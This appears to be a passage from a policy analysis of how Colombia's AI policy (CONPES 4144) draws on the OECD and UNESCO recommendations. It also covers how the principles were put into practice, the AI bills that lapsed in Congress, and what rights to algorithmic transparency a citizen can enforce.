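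Apart from the definition of ethics, the policy's treatment of mental health is the best evidence of the Recommendation's own influence. Section 4.5.6 cites UNESCO's policy area on health, under which states should regulate possible harms from AI such as depression, anxiety and social isolation. It finds that neither Colombia's 2013 mental health law nor its national mental health policy covers the effects of technology, and that the country has no statistics on them. Action line 5.6 calls for monitoring both physical and mental harm from AI. Section 4.5.6 also uses a Massachusetts Institute of Technology database of more than 700 AI risks and a study by Mental Health Europe, so UNESCO was not its only source.

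The evidence is weaker for inequality and exclusion, which section 4.5.5 covers together with the environment. The section describes the digital disadvantages of women, indigenous people, people with disabilities and those over 65. For example, only 36.5% of households with indigenous members have internet access, and 6.21% of women can use a specialised programming language, compared with 8.35% of men. It also discusses gender stereotypes in search engines and bias against LGBTIQ+ people in language models. Much of this resembles UNESCO's policy area on gender and its value of diversity and inclusion.

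On the environment, section 4.5.5 covers hardware production, water for cooling data centres, electricity and electronic waste. According to the section, Colombia's environmental accounts cannot show how much of the country's natural resource use is due to AI. UNESCO's policy area on the environment covers much the same problems. Action line 5.5 commits to promoting equity, inclusion and environmental sustainability.

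Yet section 4.5.5 never cites the UNESCO Recommendation, and the drafters might well have written a similar section without it. The section's main source on the environment is a 2022 OECD study, and its UNESCO sources are other publications, including one on the digital exclusion of indigenous people and one on bias in language models. The drafters could also have found these subjects in Colombian sources. Colombia had adopted a gender equality policy in 2022 and had older laws on equal opportunities for women, and its statistics office already published figures on internet access by income and ethnic group. The OECD's first principle also covers inequalities and the protection of natural environments.

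Showing that the policy borrowed from UNESCO would require a citation, shared wording or a proposal unique to UNESCO. The diagnosis in section 4.5.5 contains no such proposal. It does not mention UNESCO's proposal to set aside public money for gender-related schemes, or its advice against using AI where the environmental damage would be disproportionate.

Section 2.6.3 does cite UNESCO on the environment, summarising its call for states and companies to assess the direct and indirect effects of AI systems and reduce their environmental footprint, including that of data infrastructure. The section also cites a 2010 OECD recommendation on information technology and the environment. The drafters had therefore read UNESCO's provisions on the subject, which may have encouraged them to include it, but the more detailed analysis in section 4.5.5 draws more on the OECD's research.

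Section 4.5.4, on intellectual property, raises the concern that recommendation systems could worsen existing biases in a cultural sector where ethnic groups already have little presence. UNESCO's policy area on culture also deals with recommendation algorithms and local content, and the resemblance is about as close as it is on gender. But CONPES relies here on Colombia's culture ministry, the film promotion body Proimágenes and the consultancy McKinsey, which suggests that the concern did not come from UNESCO.

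### Changes from the August 2024 draft

The DNP's second draft of the policy for CONPES, dated 6 August 2024, already had a background section on ethics and governance. It also had an action line on verifying ethical principles, with the same title as line 1.3 of the approved policy. The government had thus settled on verification as an aim at least six months before it approved the policy.

One later change brought the policy closer to UNESCO's text. In the draft, the headings on harm to people in the diagnosis and the action plan covered only physical harm. The approved version adds mental harm, and it cites UNESCO's policy area on health when discussing that subject. This makes UNESCO's influence more plausible, although a comment from the health ministry or a participant in the consultations could also have prompted the change.

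The government also strengthened the action line on privacy, which both recommendations protect. It promised in the draft to monitor violations of privacy rights and in the approved text to reduce them.

By contrast, the approved CONPES 4144 gives less prominence than the draft to international cooperation, which the OECD recommends to governments. The draft included "international participation" in the title of the action line on anticipating technological change. The approved line 1.2 omits the phrase, even though the corresponding part of the diagnosis keeps it in the title and describes Colombia's links with other countries as weak between 2018 and 2022.

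## Whether the principles have been put into practice

Colombia has often cited both recommendations in its policies and has given named bodies a fair number of tasks in applying them. It has done much less to make the principles enforceable, so that people can go to a court or regulator when someone ignores them. Most of what Colombians can enforce comes from laws older than either recommendation.

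### What became of the assigned actions

The DNP tracks CONPES actions in a system called SisCONPES. According to UNESCO's readiness assessment, SisCONPES showed the 2019 policy as 98.75% complete in the first half of 2025, against a target of 100%. Work on CONPES 4144 was just beginning.

The figure for 2019 is less impressive than it looks. SisCONPES measures whether government bodies carry out their actions, and some of those actions only required writing a document. For instance, the Presidency and MinTIC could complete their action to design an ethical framework without any ministry using it. The percentage also covers the whole policy, most of which concerns other digital matters. There is no separate result for the DNP's plan to monitor the OECD recommendations, the most relevant action here.

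Some of the work reached real projects, though on a very small scale. The 2019 policy had called for regulatory sandboxes, and in 2021 the Superintendence of Industry and Commerce (SIC), which enforces data protection law, opened one for AI projects that build in privacy from the start. It accepted three projects in 2021 and 2022.

Progress on the 2025 policy, CONPES 4144, is harder to judge. In a call aligned with the policy, the science ministry offered 20 billion pesos that year for research on AI and quantum technologies. The policy's national council of AI experts was due the same year but seems to have progressed more slowly, since UNESCO's consultants were still recommending an expert advisory committee in October.

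Action 6.1 of the policy requires the procurement agency, Colombia Compra Eficiente, to publish legal guidelines for buying technology that includes AI. In November 2026 the agency had a draft guide on AI, according to El Espectador's *Gobierno busca integrar la IA a la contratación estatal* (2026). The newspaper describes a guide for using AI in the procurement process, not for buying AI systems, so the draft may not fulfil the action.

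### UNESCO's readiness assessment

The readiness assessment, published in October 2025, is the broadest review so far of Colombia's capacity to apply the UNESCO Recommendation. Consultants Germán López Ardila, Alejandra Arciniegas Gómez and Humberto Suárez Gómez wrote it for UNESCO in partnership with the Presidency's digital transformation group. The DNP and the ministries of science and information technology reviewed the text. The foreign and labour ministries, the SIC and the national statistics office supplied information.

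The consultants assessed the five dimensions of UNESCO's method mainly from laws, policy documents, official statistics and international indices. For public opinion on policy, they used consultations the government had already held. These included working groups with 137 participants and about a thousand written comments on CONPES 4144, regional dialogues with 3,173 people on the science ministry's roadmap, and MinTIC events with more than 19,000 people.

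The main findings by dimension were:

| Dimension | Strengths | Gaps |
|---|---|---|
| Legal | Laws on data protection and access to public information | No AI authority; no law on damage caused by AI; no specific rules for buying AI systems |
| Social and cultural | Above the world average for online public services | 82.6% of urban residents use the internet, but only 59.6% of rural residents |
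| Scientific and educational | At least 225 active lines of AI research | About 0.3% of GDP goes to research and development; one AI patent application in 2019–2023, against 198 in Brazil |
| Economic | 448,026 people in specialised digital occupations in 2023, up from 218,750 in 2015 | No specific data on AI's economic impact |
| Technical | 87.3 out of 100 on the World Bank's index of statistical systems | 39 data centres, concentrated in urban areas |

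The consultants point out that Colombia's AI policies do not bind the public bodies and private actors they mention. They found only one law specifically on AI, Law 2502 of 2025, which increases the penalty for impersonating someone using AI. They also describe policymaking as fragmented, but credit an inter-agency working group with recent attempts to improve coordination.

Results are mixed on gender, the environment and culture, the subjects on which UNESCO's text goes well beyond the OECD's. The DNP had commissioned a guide to detecting and reducing gender bias in AI systems, with a catalogue of tools and a decision tree, and planned to publish it in June 2025. On the environment, the consultants found that Colombian policies mention AI's demand for energy but not its carbon footprint, and that no one is required to assess a system's environmental impact before using it. Colombia has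 no specific policy on using AI to preserve cultural heritage or indigenous languages, although its general plans for culture and native languages encourage the use of digital tools.

Ethics also makes up a small part of the country's AI research. Research groups reported 1,144 AI-related products, such as articles and software, between 2020 and 2024, and 40 of them dealt with ethics.

The executive summary lists 24 recommendations. Fourteen concern governance and institutions. They include updating the 2012 data protection law, setting indicators for the ethical adoption of AI, and writing guidelines for classifying and supervising risks. The other ten concern capacity and include more money for research and more training for officials and local governments. Some recommendations repeat earlier policy. For example, the consultants recommend AI sandboxes, which CONPES 3975 ordered in 2019.

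The assessment has several weaknesses as evidence. The government was a partner in it, and the ministries responsible for AI policy commented on the text before publication. The consultants assessed Colombia's institutions and statistics rather than particular AI systems, so their findings cannot show whether a given ministry treats people fairly. The consultants also often note that nobody has evaluated the policies and laws they describe, including those on digital health, culture and the environment.

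Some of the figures are also old or hard to reconcile. One index shows that women and men have equal access to the internet, while another, from 2022, shows a gap of 14.7. The consultants write that the 2021 ethical framework tried to adopt both the OECD and UNESCO principles, although the framework predates UNESCO's Recommendation. The assessment is much more useful as an inventory of laws and institutions than as evidence of what the principles have achieved.

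### The ethics guide for public bodies

The government used the assessment in *Uso responsable de la IA*, the Presidency's new ethics guide for national public bodies. The guide refers readers to UNESCO's final report and credits Saúl Kattan, digital adviser to President Gustavo Petro, so it was probably written between October 2025 and August 2026, when Petro left office. It appears to be the guidance that CONPES 4144 required from the Presidency during 2025.

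It covers both recommendations more accurately than CONPES 4144 did. It uses the 2024 revision of the OECD recommendation. It also describes all of UNESCO's values and principles, lists every policy area, and includes the limits on social scoring and mass surveillance that the summaries in CONPES 4144 left out.

The guide also draws on United Nations principles for governing AI and on work by the Alan Turing Institute in Britain to set out principles and values for Colombia. It gives officials more help than a list of principles would, because it adds practical conditions and safeguards, as well as a worked example. The example, in an annex, is an imaginary system for deciding which patients have surgery first, based on the experience of Britain's National Health Service.

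The guide does not appear to be mandatory. Its stated purpose is to orient public bodies, and it describes itself as an indispensable step towards binding legal rules on responsible AI. It calls the need for new rules urgent, citing the readiness assessment. Officials must still obey existing laws that the guide mentions, such as the data protection law.

### The AI bills in Congress

The government had already tried to turn some of its principles into law. On 7 May 2025 the science ministry (Minciencias) sent the Senate *Por medio del cual se regula la inteligencia artificial en Colombia* (2025), a bill to regulate AI and ensure its "ethical and responsible" development. Revista Raya's *¿Por qué el Congreso de Colombia se niega a regular los usos* reports that a general AI bill numbered 442 lapsed about a month later. This was probably the same bill.

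The ministry tried again on 28 July with bill 043, which combined more than thirteen earlier proposals. Its title added "competitive and innovative" to the two original adjectives. The ministry's explainer, *ABC del Proyecto de Ley* (Minciencias, 2025), presents the bill as a way to enable AI adoption while managing risks and guaranteeing rights.

The government's bill incorporated standards from the OECD, UNESCO and the European Union, according to the news site Análisis Urbano, as well as from Brazil, Argentina and Chile. The European influence is the easiest to see. Like the EU's AI Act, bill 043 sorted AI systems by the harm they could do:

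- It banned systems that manipulate people without their knowledge or score citizens' behaviour. It also banned live facial recognition in public places, unless a judge authorised it in an urgent case such as a search for a missing person.
- It allowed high-risk uses under strict supervision. These included recruitment, state subsidies, predictions of reoffending, and investigations by police and prosecutors.
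- For most other systems, such as customer-service chatbots, the main duty was to tell people that they were dealing with AI.

The bill's ban on social scoring matches UNESCO's Recommendation, and its duty to inform people matches the OECD's transparency principle. But the EU has similar rules, so either provision could have come from there instead. The bill would also have created an AI authority under the science ministry, an unpaid council of experts, and rules on civil and criminal liability.

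President Petro asked Congress in September to treat the bill as urgent. In December the official gazette, Gaceta del Congreso, published a favourable committee report, *Informe de ponencia positiva para primer debate al Proyecto de Ley* (2025). In March 2026 the Mesa de Trabajo Multiactor sobre Regulación de Inteligencia Artificial en Colombia, a working group with members from different sectors, made a joint submission to both chambers, *Intervención ciudadana colectiva* (2026). Congress never voted on the bill, which lapsed on 19 June.

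Universidad Externado de Colombia's *Boletín Informativo LexTIC* (2026) says that an ordinary bill survives into a second legislative year only if a chamber has approved it in at least one debate. That rule fits this case better than the limit of two legislative years cited by Revista Raya, because the bill had been before Congress for only one.

Bill 042, a separate Senate proposal on the promotion and responsible use of AI, also seems to have lapsed. It had a committee report by November 2025 (Gaceta del Congreso, *Informe de ponencia para primer debate del Proyecto de Ley número 42*, 2025) and was still on the committee's agenda for its first debate on 2 June 2026 (Gaceta del Congreso, 2026). It is not on the university's list of bills that carried over.

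Congress agreed more easily on education. According to the same bulletin, a bill to modernise the school subject of technology, with AI among the new topics, had passed its fourth debate by August 2026. The bill is close to UNESCO's principle of public awareness and literacy, but it does not regulate the use of AI.

Abelardo de la Espriella became president in August 2026. AI regulation was on his government's agenda, according to Semana's *Más controles o más innovación* (2026), but Congress was handling the discussion. Members of the House had already filed a new general AI bill, number 025 of 2026, with almost the same title as the government's bill of May 2025. In early August it still had no rapporteurs, the members who prepare a bill for debate.

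Senator John Amaya Rodríguez proposed another bill. Both bills were pending in early October, according to Lozano's *¿Pagará Colombia el precio de no tener una Ley* (2026), and nothing suggests that either has since become law. Colombia therefore still seems to have no general law on AI as of December 2026.

### Algorithmic transparency: what a citizen can demand

Transparency shows how far a principle can be put into practice without such a law. The OECD's principle calls for people to be given notice and a chance to challenge harmful results. UNESCO's text also links transparency to the ability to challenge decisions, and adds that explanations should be understandable and suit the system's context and impact.

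Suppose a Colombian public body uses an AI system to rank applicants for a subsidy and turns a woman down. She can begin by asking whether the body used AI and how. Article 23 of the Constitution gives her the right to petition the authorities, Law 1755 of 2015 regulates that right, and Law 1712 of 2014 makes disclosure of public information the general rule. UNESCO's consultants conclude that people can use these provisions to ask about AI in the public sector.

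A public body can refuse a request for information on grounds such as other people's privacy, public security or trade secrets. A requester who thinks the refusal violates their rights can file a *tutela*, a fast court action to protect fundamental rights. Some public bodies still answer late or make specific information hard to find, according to the inspector general's index of compliance with the transparency law.

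People in Colombia have rights over their personal data. Under Law 1581 of 2012, anyone who processes their data must tell them the purpose, and they can have mistakes corrected. The Superintendence of Industry and Commerce (SIC) can penalize violations. In 2024 it issued a circular confirming that this law and an earlier one on credit and financial data apply to AI systems. These rights cover private companies as well as the state, so they would help someone who was refused a loan by a bank.

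Her position is weaker on the decision itself. The constitutional right to due process applies to administrative decisions, but Colombia has no specific rule on due process when AI is involved, so she would have to argue from general principles that the body owed her an explanation of how the system ranked her. No AI statute requires the body to tell her about the system before she asks. Bill 043 would have gone further by placing subsidies in the high-risk category.

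The Constitutional Court strengthened the right to information in ruling T-067 of 2025. A citizen had requested the source code of CoronApp, the government's COVID-19 app, and the court ordered its disclosure. The right of access can therefore extend to the code behind a public system. However, source code would not necessarily explain why our applicant was turned down, because the result may also depend on her data and on what the system learned in training.

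In ruling T-323 of 2024, the Court reviewed a judge's use of ChatGPT in a case about a child with autism. It found no violation of due process because the judge had reached his decision before consulting the chatbot. It also ordered the judiciary's governing council to issue guidance on generative AI, and the council adopted guidelines that December. In both cases the enforceable right came from the Constitution, and Colombia's acceptance of the OECD or UNESCO text would not have been enough for a citizen to obtain either order.

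Most of this woman's rights would exist even if Colombia had accepted neither recommendation. The Constitution dates from 1991, and the three main laws were in force by 2015, before either recommendation was adopted. The recommendations describe fairly well what she should be able to demand, but she has to rely on other rules to demand it.

### Voluntary or binding rules

Critics argue that the voluntary approach is not enough, as in the 2023 law article *La necesidad de un marco ético y legal obligatorio*. UNESCO takes a similar position. In her foreword to the readiness assessment, its acting assistant director-general, Lidia Brito, writes that the Recommendation rests on the belief that light regulation is insufficient. The 2026 Semana opinion column *Colombia tiene documentos sobre IA, lo que no tiene es una política* complains in its title that Colombia has documents on AI but no policy.

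Víctor Muñoz and his co-authors, however, defended the 2021 framework as soft law, partly because the government could adopt and adjust it quickly. The technology industry has since made a related argument about timing. It asked Congress to shelve the government's bill, pointing out that 91.8% of Colombian companies are small or medium-sized and that only 2.4% of those use AI, according to Lozano.

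That is a reasonable argument against burdening small companies, but it hardly applies to the state. Several of the bill's high-risk uses, including subsidies and criminal investigations, were in the public sector. A person affected by such a decision cannot go elsewhere, and a voluntary code gives her no remedy.

The argument about speed is stronger, because Colombia had an ethical framework in 2021, while general AI bills lapsed in 2025 and 2026. Soft rules have also helped to some extent to make the case for legislation, since the new ethics guide uses the principles to argue for binding rules. They have not yet led to a general AI law.

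Binding rules do not have to become obsolete as quickly as defenders of soft law fear. The 2012 data protection law was not tied to a particular technology, so the SIC could apply it to AI twelve years later with a circular. A short law giving people a right to notice, an explanation and human review could work similarly, with guides covering the technical details.
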